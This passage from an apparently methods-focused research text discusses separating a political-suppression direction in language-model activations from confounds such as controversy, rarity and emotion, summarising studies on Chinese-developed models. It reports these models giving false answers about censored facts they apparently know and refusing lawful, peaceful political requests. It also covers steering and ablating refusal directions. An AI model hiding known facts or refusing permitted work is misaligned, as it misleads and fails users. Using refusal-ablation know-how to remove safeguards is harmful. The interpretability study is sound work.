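None of the control sets in use balances every trait at once, but a researcher can also test the traits one at a time, using prompts that involve either the trait or suppression but not both. For controversy, these would be heated disputes that the model discusses freely, and forbidden subjects that hardly anyone argues about. The researcher computes the direction without these prompts, then measures how far along it they fall.

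The earlier three-feature example shows what to expect. Take new prompts that are as controversial as the sensitive ones but match the ordinary ones in suppression and rarity. Along the contrastive direction, they lie some fraction of the way from the ordinary prompts to the sensitive ones. For any feature $j$, that fraction is

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{\Delta_j^2}{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}$$

The uncontrolled gaps are 0.6 for suppression, 1.8 for controversy and 0.5 for rarity. With these gaps, controversy alone moves a prompt 84 per cent of the way, suppression alone 9 per cent and rarity alone 6 per cent. With the controlled gaps, suppression alone moves it 95 per cent of the way. The formula assumes perpendicular features, so it will fit real prompts only roughly.

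The table lists some candidate prompts. They all concern China, which keeps the country constant.

| Trait | Trait strong, subject permitted | Trait weak, subject forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Controversy | Whether traditional Chinese medicine works; whether families should pay bride prices | The year of the Tiananmen protests |
| Rarity | A little-known flood or local festival | The Tiananmen crackdown, which many sources outside China describe |
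| Grim subject | The 1937 Nanjing massacre; the 1976 Tangshan earthquake | The Dalai Lama's birthday celebrations; jokes comparing Xi Jinping to Winnie-the-Pooh |

The researcher still has to check how the model responds to each prompt.

### Controversy

Controversy can be mistaken for suppression because models often treat disputed subjects cautiously. A model may open with a warning that opinions differ, set out both sides and decline to choose between them. The answer withholds no facts, but a judge looking for evasion may rate it as evasive.

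Ratings of controversy depend on who gives them. Taiwan's status divides readers across the world, but readers in mainland China rarely see public disagreement about it, partly because of censorship. Ratings from the mainland alone could therefore understate how controversial forbidden subjects are. A researcher can collect ratings in several places and ask separately how much people disagree about a subject and how strongly they feel about it.

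None of the existing control sets balances both country and controversy. Questions about heated domestic disputes in China, such as those over bride prices and traditional medicine, can match the forbidden questions on both. If these questions lie close to the forbidden ones along the direction, the direction mostly represents controversy. If they lie close to the ordinary questions, controversy can't explain much of the direction.

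Calm questions on forbidden subjects are harder to find, because a calmer question may no longer trigger suppression. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) uses 31 facts on eight subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, written at up to four levels from neutral to provocative. It compares each true statement with false ones of the kind a censored model would rank higher, and a positive margin means that the model ranks the true statement higher. An 8-billion-parameter model had a margin of +17.96 for the neutral statement that the government deployed the army against civilian protesters at Tiananmen, and −17.56 for the provocative statement that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China.

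This pair doesn't show that tone made the difference, because the two statements assert different facts. The model's training may have discouraged it from admitting censorship more than from mentioning the army. Writing the same fact in each tone would be a better test. If the model states the fact when the wording is neutral but denies it when the wording is provocative, the researcher also gets one answered and one suppressed prompt on the same subject.

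### Rarity and surprisal

Rarity can look like suppression because a model trained on little text about an event may answer vaguely or decline. Censors delete posts about forbidden events, so these events are probably rarer in Chinese text than permitted events of similar importance. This problem doesn't show up when comparing the Tiananmen crackdown with tea, because both are well known. It matters more for the hundreds of lesser incidents in collections of censored topics.

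One measure of rarity is how often a name appears in a large body of text. Another is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is in its context:

$$s(w_i) = -\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to word $w_i$ given the words before it. A researcher would choose permitted events whose names are about as rare as those of the forbidden events, then word the questions so that both sets have similar average surprisal.

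Frequency and surprisal are hard to separate. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, compared them for 15,155 metaphorical words, using eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They estimated frequency from both general English and Pythia's training text. The rank correlation between rarity and surprisal ranged from 0.40 to 0.61 across the sizes and was lower in larger models. Early in the smallest model's training, it reached 0.95.

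A correlation of 0.61 means that one measure accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in the other's ranking, and a correlation of 0.40 only 16 per cent. Matching on frequency alone would therefore leave most of the variation in surprisal uncontrolled. But the measures overlap enough that a direction related to one will often be related to the other. To find out which one matters, a researcher could include familiar words in unexpected combinations, which have high surprisal even though the words are common.

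To avoid overmatching, the surprisal should come from a model without political censorship. Censorship training can change the probabilities a model gives to true statements, as the negative margin for the Tiananmen statement suggests.

The right text to count a name's frequency in also depends on the model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) collected the names of 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided them into ten groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and added 240 invented names of similar token length. Probes could tell real names from invented ones in all four model families tested. In the two families adapted to Polish, the probes' scores also rose with page views, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the other two, Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11.

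Page views were a poor guide to how familiar Qwen3 was with a name, at least as the probes measured familiarity. Counts of Chinese subjects could mislead in the same way if a researcher takes them from English text or from the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Before matching prompts on such a count, it is worth checking whether it predicts how many questions about *permitted* subjects the model can answer.

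### Not knowing and not saying

Even well-matched prompts don't show whether the model has learned the answer. A model can only suppress an answer it has learned, so researchers need evidence of that as well as of the topic's rarity.

One approach is to look for activation features that track whether the model can recall facts about a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and excluded the rest. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones, including the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version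 of the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. They call this "knowledge refusal" to distinguish it from refusing for safety.

Later work casts doubt on how much the model normally relies on this feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong steering effect, but only by pushing the feature far beyond its usual range. When they copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, the model's refusal rate rose by only a small fraction of the normal gap between the two kinds of question. The feature can still be used to measure familiarity, but a high value doesn't establish that ignorance caused a refusal.

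Models also differ in how they handle unfamiliar names. Of Brzezinka's twelve models, only Gemma-4-12B tended to decline questions about such names. Qwen3-14B's activations distinguished real names from invented ones, but it usually made up an answer, so this familiarity signal had little connection to declining. Even for the most-viewed tenth of the Polish names, only 16 per cent of its answers were correct.

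There is good evidence that censored models contain much of the political information they leave out of their answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 censored topics and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models often gave false answers but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. Over ten answers per question, the smaller model gave 26 per cent of the facts. This rose to 73 per cent after training on general examples of honesty, which contained nothing about the censored topics and so could not have taught the model the missing facts.

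Two further results support this. Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own answers, presented as another model's, and it identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. Probes trained on unrelated true-or-false material also picked out many of the false answers. These results call for some caution because the team preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. The smaller model may still have withheld the 27 per cent of facts that never appeared in its answers, or it may never have learned them.

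A researcher can compare forbidden facts that the model has produced with permitted facts that it has never produced. Invented events are also useful because there are no facts about them to suppress. If the model refuses on political grounds to discuss a protest that never happened, the kind of subject must have triggered the refusal.

| Prompt | Projection if the direction represents ignorance | Projection if it represents suppression |
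|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event, facts known but withheld | Low | High |
| Obscure permitted event, facts unknown | High | Low |
| Invented protest, refused on political grounds | High | High |

By the definition used so far, the model suppresses nothing about an invented protest, since it has no answer to withhold. The high projection in the last column is based on the assumption that the same internal policy operates anyway. Prompts about invented protests are best for finding out what triggers the policy, while the first two rows are best for telling suppression from ignorance.

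### Emotional valence and arousal

Many forbidden events involve killing or imprisonment, so a direction computed from them may partly represent grimness. Psychologists usually describe emotion by its valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and its arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. Matching on valence alone would treat a funeral and a riot as similar because both are unpleasant, even though the riot is more agitated.

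Lexicons provide ratings for individual words. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found directions for valence and arousal inside three models and compared them with human ratings of 44,728 English words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends more on context, which a single word doesn't provide. This is a reason to have people rate whole prompts instead of adding up word scores.

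Emotion and refusal also overlap inside the model. When Sun and colleagues lowered arousal in Llama by a moderate amount, refusals of harmful requests rose from 86.5 to 93.5 per cent. Raising arousal by the same amount reduced them to 59.5 per cent. Changing valence had less consistent effects. They attribute this to the words that typically open a refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", being unpleasant and low in arousal, so that pushing the model away from unpleasant, low-arousal language makes those words less likely.

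If they are right, a refusal direction will have a somewhat negative valence even when the prompts are perfectly balanced for emotion, because the model is about to produce negative words. Matching prompts on the model's internal valence could then remove part of the refusal signal. Matching them on human ratings avoids this problem.

Emotion can also make a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) placed a calm or distressed opening before each of 512 requests, half of them harmless, without changing the request itself. One calm opening was "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced." The distressed openings had a similar form. A human rater and GPT-4o rated the distressed versions 2.73 points higher on a five-point distress scale and about as natural as the calm ones.

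On the 128 harmless requests kept for testing, distress raised the refusal rate from 18.23 to 21.35 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, a difference of only a few requests, and from 5.73 to 22.92 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The activations for these requests also moved towards refusal, by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, but those for harmful requests hardly moved.

When the team rewrote the requests to weave the distress into them, explicit refusals became rare, but the models often comforted the user without addressing the request. This happened for 34 of 124 harmless requests in Llama and 36 of 124 in Qwen, compared with 5 and 10 of 128 when the distress came in a separate opening. The main refusal measure missed most of these cases. It gave rates of about 7 per cent for Llama and 6 per cent for Qwen, although roughly a third of the requests in each model got no substantive answer.

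Miao and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect by subtracting the average shift that distress caused in features related to refusal. Subtracting the shift at its measured size reduced refusals by only 0.52 percentage points in Llama and 4.17 in Qwen. Subtracting 20 times the shift in Llama and 10 times in Qwen reduced refusals of distressed but harmless requests to 7.29 per cent in both models. In Llama, the larger subtraction also reduced refusals of calm, harmless requests from 18.23 to 4.17 per cent. At that strength it affects refusal in general, so distress may not have caused all the refusals it removed.

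These results seem to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that higher arousal reduces refusal, since distress is an agitated state. But when they added negative emotional phrases to prompts, the activations moved towards lower valence and *lower* arousal. The model's arousal scale may not match what readers mean by agitation, which is another reason to rely on human ratings.

EmoRSS concerns a distressed user, while prompts about Tiananmen concern a distressing event, usually in a neutral tone. The user's tone and the event therefore need separate controls. A researcher can control for tone by putting the same calm and distressed openings before both forbidden and permitted questions. The Nanjing massacre can serve as a control for the event, because it also involved mass killing in China but the government commemorates it. If questions about Nanjing lie as far along the direction as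 questions about Tiananmen, the direction may represent little more than atrocity.

Cheerful questions about forbidden subjects help distinguish suppression from negative emotional valence. A question about the Dalai Lama's birthday celebrations should have a high projection on a suppression direction if the model avoids the question, despite its pleasant content. Such questions may be scarce, and the model will still associate many of them with repression because its training text often mentions both together. Raters' judgments that a question is cheerful therefore don't establish what the model associates with it.

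### Criticism, coordination and country

In political prompts, valence can also refer to attitude to the government, but research on Chinese censors suggests that this attitude is not what triggers censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the political scientists King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that even harsh criticism of the government could stay online, while censors disproportionately removed content that might help people act together. Their 2014 work added randomised experiments and participant observation. The usual explanation is that rulers can learn about problems from criticism, whereas coordination can turn scattered discontent into protest.

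Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots draw the same line. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and varied three things independently:

- **Referent:** the request is about cities in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place.
- **Collective-action potential:** the citizen wants to organise others, for example in a petition or strike, or to write something alone, such as an opinion piece.
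- **Attitude:** the citizen supports or opposes the government's policy.

This gives twelve combinations, which they repeated for 18 topics such as pensions, voting rules and online speech, making 216 political requests. Within each topic, switching the referent changed only the place names and the word for the government. The requests to organise and the requests to write alone were nearly the same length. Another 12 requests were apolitical, such as one to organise a charity book drive for a library.

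The table shows how often four Chinese-developed models refused the requests in English. The rates for attitude and organising are averages over all three kinds of place.

| Request | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| About China | 86.1 |
| About a foreign country | 24.0 |
| About a fictional place | 28.5 |
| Supports the government, written alone | 23.6 |
| Supports the government, organises others | 53.7 |
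| Opposes the government, written alone | 41.7 |
| Opposes the government, organises others | 65.7 |

Organising others added 27.1 points to the refusal rate, compared with 15.0 for opposing the government. The models refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of the government, a higher rate than for requests to write criticism without organising anyone. Hostility to the government therefore doesn't fully explain the refusals, and researchers can use these pro-government requests as examples of prompts that are positive in attitude but likely to be suppressed.

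The models also refused 42 per cent of the critical requests that involved no organising, so they were less selective than the censors King, Pan and Roberts described. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* audited DeepSeek and found the clearest differences between its written reasoning and its final answer on prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or contained mobilising language, which points to both kinds of trigger. Those prompts came from an archive and may have differed in other ways, so the factorial experiment is stronger evidence on this point.

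Liu and colleagues used the apolitical requests to check whether the models refuse requests about organising even when politics isn't involved. Organising raised refusals of these requests by 8 points, leaving a difference of about 19 points that seems specific to politics. But the 8 points correspond to only two refusals, since 12 requests put to four models give only 48 answers. The 19-point difference was statistically significant when they treated the topics as the independent units (p = 0.037), but not when they treated the four models as the units (p = 0.26).

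Averages conceal large differences between the models:

| Model | Refused, China (%) | Refused, foreign country (%) | Effect of organising (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6 | 61.1 | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 | 12.5 | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 11.1 | +19 |

DeepSeek refused nearly all requests about China and few others, whether or not they involved organising. Its refusal rate for China was already so high that organising could raise it almost no further, but organising didn't raise the rate for other countries either. The average effect of 27 points therefore doesn't describe any model well, and Doubao accounts for most of the refusals about foreign countries.

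The effect of the place names also has more than one possible explanation. The fictional places had English-sounding names such as Fairhaven, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the Chinese government from that of Chinese names. Including invented Chinese cities would help separate them. A model might also refuse because organising a protest is riskier for the user in China, and the US-developed models in the study, which refused much less often overall, also refused more often when a request concerned China.

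The gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was 62 points in English but only 18 in Chinese, while the effect of organising stayed at almost 30. But 23 per cent of the Chinese answers to political requests were heavily qualified or deflected the request, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting these answers as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese to 32 points.

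### Requests that models could classify but refused

A model might refuse harmless criticism because it can't tell criticism from mobilisation. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the Chinese-developed models the same requests in Chinese, but asked them only to classify each request's potential for collective action. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi classified every request. They labelled 95.2 per cent of the political requests that didn't involve organising as non-mobilising. For political requests that did involve organising, 647 of their 648 labels were "mobilising".

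These three models had nevertheless refused to help with 20.6 per cent of the requests they labelled non-mobilising, ranging from 8 per cent for Kimi to 35 per cent for DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues infer that the models can tell mobilising requests from non-mobilising ones but don't apply the distinction when deciding whether to help. The comparison pairs labels given in Chinese with refusals in English, so the difference in language could explain some of the mismatch. Labels also count as "correct" if they match the team's own coding.

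Doubao, by contrast, refused to classify 62 of the 432 political items, counting each request once for each of the two versions of the question. All but one of these refusals concerned organising in China. Doubao refused 85 per cent of the items in that group but classified all the apolitical requests.

This test separates recognition from response, as the harmfulness question did for Zhao, Huang and colleagues. It is especially informative for DeepSeek, which recognised organising almost perfectly but did not refuse more often because of it. Merely mentioning the activity often prevented Doubao from answering, so asking it what it recognises can't measure recognition separately from response.

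### Carrying the experiment over to activations

The factorial experiment measured replies, so it doesn't establish what any direction represents. Researchers could find out by recording the activation for each of the 216 requests in a model with available weights and estimating how the projection depends on the three traits:

$$x(p)\cdot\hat r = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{China}(p) + \beta_2 \text{Organising}(p) + \beta_3 \text{Opposition}(p) + \varepsilon(p)$$

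Each trait is 1 if the request has it and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon(p)$ is the residual. The direction $\hat r$ should come from other prompts, so that the same data doesn't both define and test it. If $\hat r$ represents suppression, the coefficients should follow the model's pattern of refusals.

This test is demanding because DeepSeek and Qwen can both recognise organising, but only Qwen refused more often because of it. A direction that represents recognised coordination could have a large $\beta_2$ in both models, whereas a suppression direction should have a large $\beta_2$ in Qwen and one close to zero in DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the platforms' own filters as refusals, so the test would work best with versions of the models that run locally.

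The coefficient for China is harder to interpret, because names like Guangzhou and Lyon will produce different activations even in a model that answers everything. Apolitical requests set in the same cities can remove much of this difference:

$$(\bar x_{\text{China}}^{\text{political}} - \bar x_{\text{foreign}}^{\text{political}}) - (\bar x_{\text{China}}^{\text{apolitical}} - \bar x_{\text{foreign}}^{\text{apolitical}})$$

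A request about a book drive in Guangzhou and one about a petition in Guangzhou share a place name, so the name's effect cancels if it is the same in both. The result still includes anything specific to *politics* in China, such as its greater risk to the user. Keeping the noise low would also require far more than 12 apolitical requests.

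## Removing measured confounds and bounding unmeasured ones

Matching prompts reduces confounding before a researcher computes a direction. A researcher who already has the direction, or can't find enough matched prompts, can adjust the direction afterwards. Most such adjustments require measuring the confounder. If a trait wasn't measured, the researcher can only calculate how strong a confounder it would have to be to explain the result.

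### Subtracting a known direction

Suppose a researcher has a censorship direction $v$ and wants to remove controversy from it. They first compute a controversy direction from separate prompts, by subtracting the average activation for bland permitted questions from the average for heated permitted ones. With $c$ for this direction scaled to length one, the adjusted direction is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot c)\,c$$

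This is the ablation formula applied to the direction instead of an activation. The result is at right angles to $c$, so moving an activation along $c$ no longer changes its projection on $v'$. To remove several confounds at once, the researcher puts their directions in the columns of a matrix $C$ and uses

$$v' = v - C(C^{\top}C + \lambda I)^{-1}C^{\top}v$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this removes everything in $v$ that any combination of the columns can produce. Ridge, with $\lambda$ above zero, removes less, which is useful when two columns are nearly parallel, as directions for controversy and grimness might be. If two unit-length columns have a cosine of 0.98, the small difference between them is probably mostly noise, but $\lambda = 0$ removes all of $v$'s component along that difference, just as it does along the part they share. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ridge removes 95 per cent of the component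 along the shared part and only 17 per cent of the component along the difference. The drawback is that 5 per cent of the shared confound remains.

Both versions assume that each confound has a fixed direction, that the researcher has estimated it accurately, and that nothing worth keeping lies along it. The accuracy of the estimate matters a great deal. In the uncontrolled version of the earlier three-feature example, removing the exact controversy direction raises the cosine with suppression from 0.31 to 0.77. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one, the cosine with suppression rises only to 0.54, because the subtraction leaves some controversy behind and adds noise of length 0.71, more than the suppression gap of 0.6. At the noise level assumed in the earlier calculation of how many pairs a study needs, about 27 prompts in each group would give an estimate that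 accurate.

Frank used the ridge version to protect a model's other abilities when he ablated the political direction. He recorded activations for eight prompts on each of five subjects (maths, coding, reasoning, writing and safety). For each subject, $C$ had two columns, the average activation and the axis along which the eight activations varied most. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the overlap between the political direction and these columns fell from about 7 per cent to about zero. The adjusted and raw directions gave identical refusal rates in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the only model for which he logged both versions at every layer.

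This result is unsurprising, because removing a component 7 per cent as long as the vector turns it by only about 4 degrees. Refusal rates may also have been too insensitive a measure. In Frank's separate control experiments, the same model refused only 2 of 48 prompts (4.2 per cent) before any intervention.

The result also has no bearing on controversy, rarity or emotion, because Frank did not include them in $C$. Frank used averages, but anyone adding these should use differences between groups, because the average activation for controversial prompts is mostly what all prompts have in common, and a difference of means has already cancelled that.

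### Weighting by the covariance

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, adjusts the direction without anyone naming the confounds:

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_S - \mu_C)$$

$\mu_S$ and $\mu_C$ are the average activations of the sensitive and comparison prompts, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of axes along which prompts in the same group differ widely. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the score that best separates them. If there are fewer prompts than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so $\lambda$ must be above zero.

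The method removes a confound only if the confound varies a lot within each group. If the sensitive prompts are all similarly controversial and the comparison prompts are all similarly bland, controversy reliably separates the groups, so the method gives it *more* weight.

García-Ferrero and colleagues may have run into this problem, because they used the covariance of the compliant prompts alone, and general questions about China probably vary little in controversy. Suppose that, in the three-feature example, controversy has a standard deviation of 0.25 among the comparison prompts and the other two features have 0.5. Covariance weighting then lowers the cosine with suppression from 0.31 to 0.08. In the earlier calculation, where controversy had a standard deviation of 1.5, the weighting raised the cosine to 0.74. Suppression may also vary little among prompts that the model answers, which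 would increase its weight too, but the formula would increase the weight of both features regardless of which one the researcher wants.

Frank writes that his procedure follows theirs, but the two are different operations. He removed named directions, while García-Ferrero and colleagues reweighted every axis.

They compared directions with and without covariance weighting in their 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before steering, the model refused 92.35 per cent of the political test prompts and 99 of 100 harmful requests. In the table, "scored" means that they weighted each prompt in proportion to its refusal score, measured from a neutral point.

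| Training prompts | Political refusals (%), without weighting | Political refusals (%), with weighting | Harmful requests refused (%), without | Harmful requests refused (%), with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China only | 33.24 | 27.06 | 81 | 82 |
| China only, scored | 55.00 | 47.35 | 91 | 90 |
| Extended | 58.82 | 67.07 | 92 | 87 |
| Extended, scored | 33.73 | 23.82 | 84 | 99 |

Political refusals were lower with covariance weighting in three of the four comparisons. However, an automatic search chose the steering strength and the number of layers separately for each direction, and it chose the same settings for both only in the second row. In the last row, it chose 8 layers without weighting and 16 layers at a lower strength with weighting. The weighting may therefore not account for the whole difference.

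The last row is still the best evidence that an adjusted direction can be selective, because political refusals fell sharply while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 99 per cent. The same method was less selective in two 4-billion-parameter models, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 78 per cent in one and from 99 to 55 per cent in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent different kinds of refusal more similarly. Even in the large model, the direction may not represent suppression alone, because steering might also weaken the model's detection of sensitive topics.

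### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Covariance weighting can make a direction better at detecting a concept but worse at changing the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this by varying $\lambda$ in the discriminant formula. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction takes full account of the covariance, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the difference of means. They tried 13 values, plus the difference of means, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from Meta, Alibaba and Google.

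They expressed $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-group variance per dimension, because raw values aren't comparable between models. $\tau$ was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. García-Ferrero and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which would be substantial regularisation in that Llama model and almost none in that Gemma model.

To compare steering fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each intervention so that all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random example without it.

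Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detectors steered about as well as the difference of means, and intermediate directions steered 27 to 56 per cent better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 per cent in Qwen. In all three models, the best direction for detection still differed from the best direction for steering.

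A simplified activation with two entries shows why this happens. Suppose the first entry contains suppression plus irrelevant topic variation, and the second contains only the same topic variation. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the topic. But steering along that detector also lowers the second entry, which has no effect on suppression. If the two groups have the same mix of topics, the difference of means is nonzero only in the first entry.

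Refusal may behave differently from truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker also computed directions for "unknown", from factual questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. The model had declined 68 to 92 per cent of these questions, so the directions probably represent declining as well as ignorance. On questions that the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering with the detector made it decline 28 percentage points more often in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 30 and 18 for the difference of means. The gap was clear only in Llama, at 32 against 44. A researcher with an adjusted censorship direction should therefore check detection and steering separately.

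### An experiment with a planted topic

With real prompts, nobody knows how much of a direction is contamination. In the topic-skew experiment mentioned earlier, Xenos and colleagues (October 2026) avoided this problem by introducing a confound themselves. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and sorted the instructions into five topic clusters by their activations. They then built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single cluster.

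An AI judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The mean-based vector is the average activation for a concept minus the average across all concepts.

| Method | Training set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-based vector | Natural mix | 0.565 |
| Mean-based vector | Skewed | 0.306 |
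| Mean-based vector, minus the known topic direction | Skewed | 0.583 |
| Contrastive covariance | Skewed | 0.543 |

The skewed mean-based vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so removing that direction left only 53 per cent of the vector's length. The score recovered completely, which suggests that nearly everything removed was contamination. The slight improvement on the natural mix could come from imbalances in that mix or from chance, since there were only ten concepts.

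Contrastive covariance, the team's own method, almost matched this without topic labels. For each concept it computes

$$A = S_{\text{target}} - \frac{q}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} S_k$$

where $S_{\text{target}}$ measures how far the target concept's activations spread from a common centre along each axis, $S_k$ does the same for each of $n$ other concepts, and $q$ sets how heavily the others count. The leading eigenvectors of $A$ are the axes along which the target spreads much more than the others do. The method keeps only the part of the mean-based vector that lies along these axes. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071, and it retained 88 per cent of its score on the natural mix.

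If this method were applied to censorship, its results would depend on which other sets of prompts the researcher includes. If the forbidden questions are the only controversial ones, controversy will look specific to the target, and the method will keep it. Including several sets of heated but permitted disputes would reveal that controversy is shared across topics. In a separate test on AxBench, Xenos and colleagues found that adding five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and that performance declined between 20 and 50 concepts.

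### Over-adjustment

Removing the topic did no harm in that experiment because the topic had nothing to do with the concepts. Emotional valence may have a lot to do with suppression, since refusals tend to open with unpleasant words. Suppose that the true suppression direction $s$ and the valence direction $c$, both of length one, have a cosine of 0.6. Removing valence gives

$$s' = s - 0.6\,c, \qquad \lVert s' \rVert = \sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$$

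The adjusted vector keeps 0.8 of the original length, and the part it loses is a real part of suppression. If a researcher then ablated the adjusted direction, a suppression signal of length one would keep 0.6 of its length, all of it along the valence axis. The model might keep refusing, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction played no role in refusals.

Projection causes this problem because it removes the whole valence axis, although the confounding comes only from the gap in valence between the two groups of prompts. Suppose the difference of means is $0.6\,s + 1.0\,c$, where the second term arises because the sensitive prompts are grimmer. The component of this difference along valence is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.36$, of which 1.0 is confounding and 0.36 comes from suppression. Projection subtracts all 1.36, whereas matching the prompts on human ratings of valence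 would remove only the 1.0.

A regression on the individual prompts can do the same without matched pairs:

$$x(p) = b + D(p)\,\beta_D + Z(p)\,\beta_Z + e(p)$$

Here $D(p)$ is 1 if the model suppresses its answer to prompt $p$ and 0 otherwise, $Z(p)$ is the human rating of the prompt's valence, and $\beta_D$ is the adjusted direction. This direction can still point partly along the valence axis if the effect of suppression does. The regression needs suppressed and answered prompts with similar ratings. If every suppressed prompt is grim and every answered one is cheerful, the regression relies on the assumption that valence has the same linear effect everywhere.

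Removing the model's recognition of a sensitive topic carries the same risk, unless the researcher wants only the response policy. It helps to report how much of the vector's length any adjustment removed. A loss of 2 per cent hardly matters, but if half is lost, the conclusion depends on whether the removed part was a confound.

### The E-value for refusal rates

None of these methods can be relied on to remove a trait that nobody thought to measure. In 2017 the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value as a way to describe how strong such a trait would have to be. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

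$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

To see where this comes from, suppose that a hidden trait is $a$ times as common in the exposed group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by $b$. The largest risk ratio that the trait can produce by itself is

$$\frac{ab}{a + b - 1}$$

The formula comes from setting $a$ and $b$ to $E$, equating the fraction to $RR$ and solving for $E$. A confounder weaker than $E$ in one respect must be stronger than $E$ in the other to explain the whole ratio.

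The four Chinese-developed models in Liu and colleagues' factorial experiment refused 86.1 per cent of political requests about China and 24.0 per cent of those about a foreign country. The ratio is 3.59, which gives

$$E = 3.59 + \sqrt{3.59 \times 2.59} \approx 6.6$$

For example, suppose all the requests about China and 15 per cent of the foreign ones had some hidden trait. If the models refused 86.1 per cent of requests with the trait and 13.0 per cent of those without it, the refusal rates would match those observed, even if China itself made no difference.

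Liu and colleagues wrote minimal pairs of requests, one about China and one about a foreign country, that differed in little but the place names. Both versions averaged 55.5 words, and their average lengths differed by 1.5 characters. A trait such as politeness or urgency therefore can't be more common in one version. An E-value of 6.6 would be reassuring in an ordinary observational study, because few confounders are that strong, but this design has already ruled out the sort of confounder that the E-value is meant to assess.

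The remaining traits, such as the greater legal risk in China, come with the names and so apply to every pair. If all the requests about China have a trait and none of the foreign ones do, $a$ is infinite and the fraction above reduces to $b$. The trait then has to multiply refusals by only 3.59, the observed ratio, to explain the result. The E-value's margin above that ratio therefore doesn't help rule out the explanations that are still plausible. The E-value also can't show whether legal risk is a confounder or part of what it means for a request to be about China.

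Comparing E-values can be misleading too. Counting answers instead of refusals in the same data gives 76.0 per cent for foreign requests and 13.9 per cent for requests about China, a ratio of 5.47 and an E-value of 10.4. Doubao refused more of the requests about China than DeepSeek did, but its E-value is about 2.6, compared with about 16 for DeepSeek, because it also refused most of the foreign requests. The US-developed models refused 22.9 per cent of requests about China and none of the foreign ones, so their E-value is infinite, even though this gap is much smaller than the 62 points in the Chinese-developed models.

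### A parallel bound for a direction

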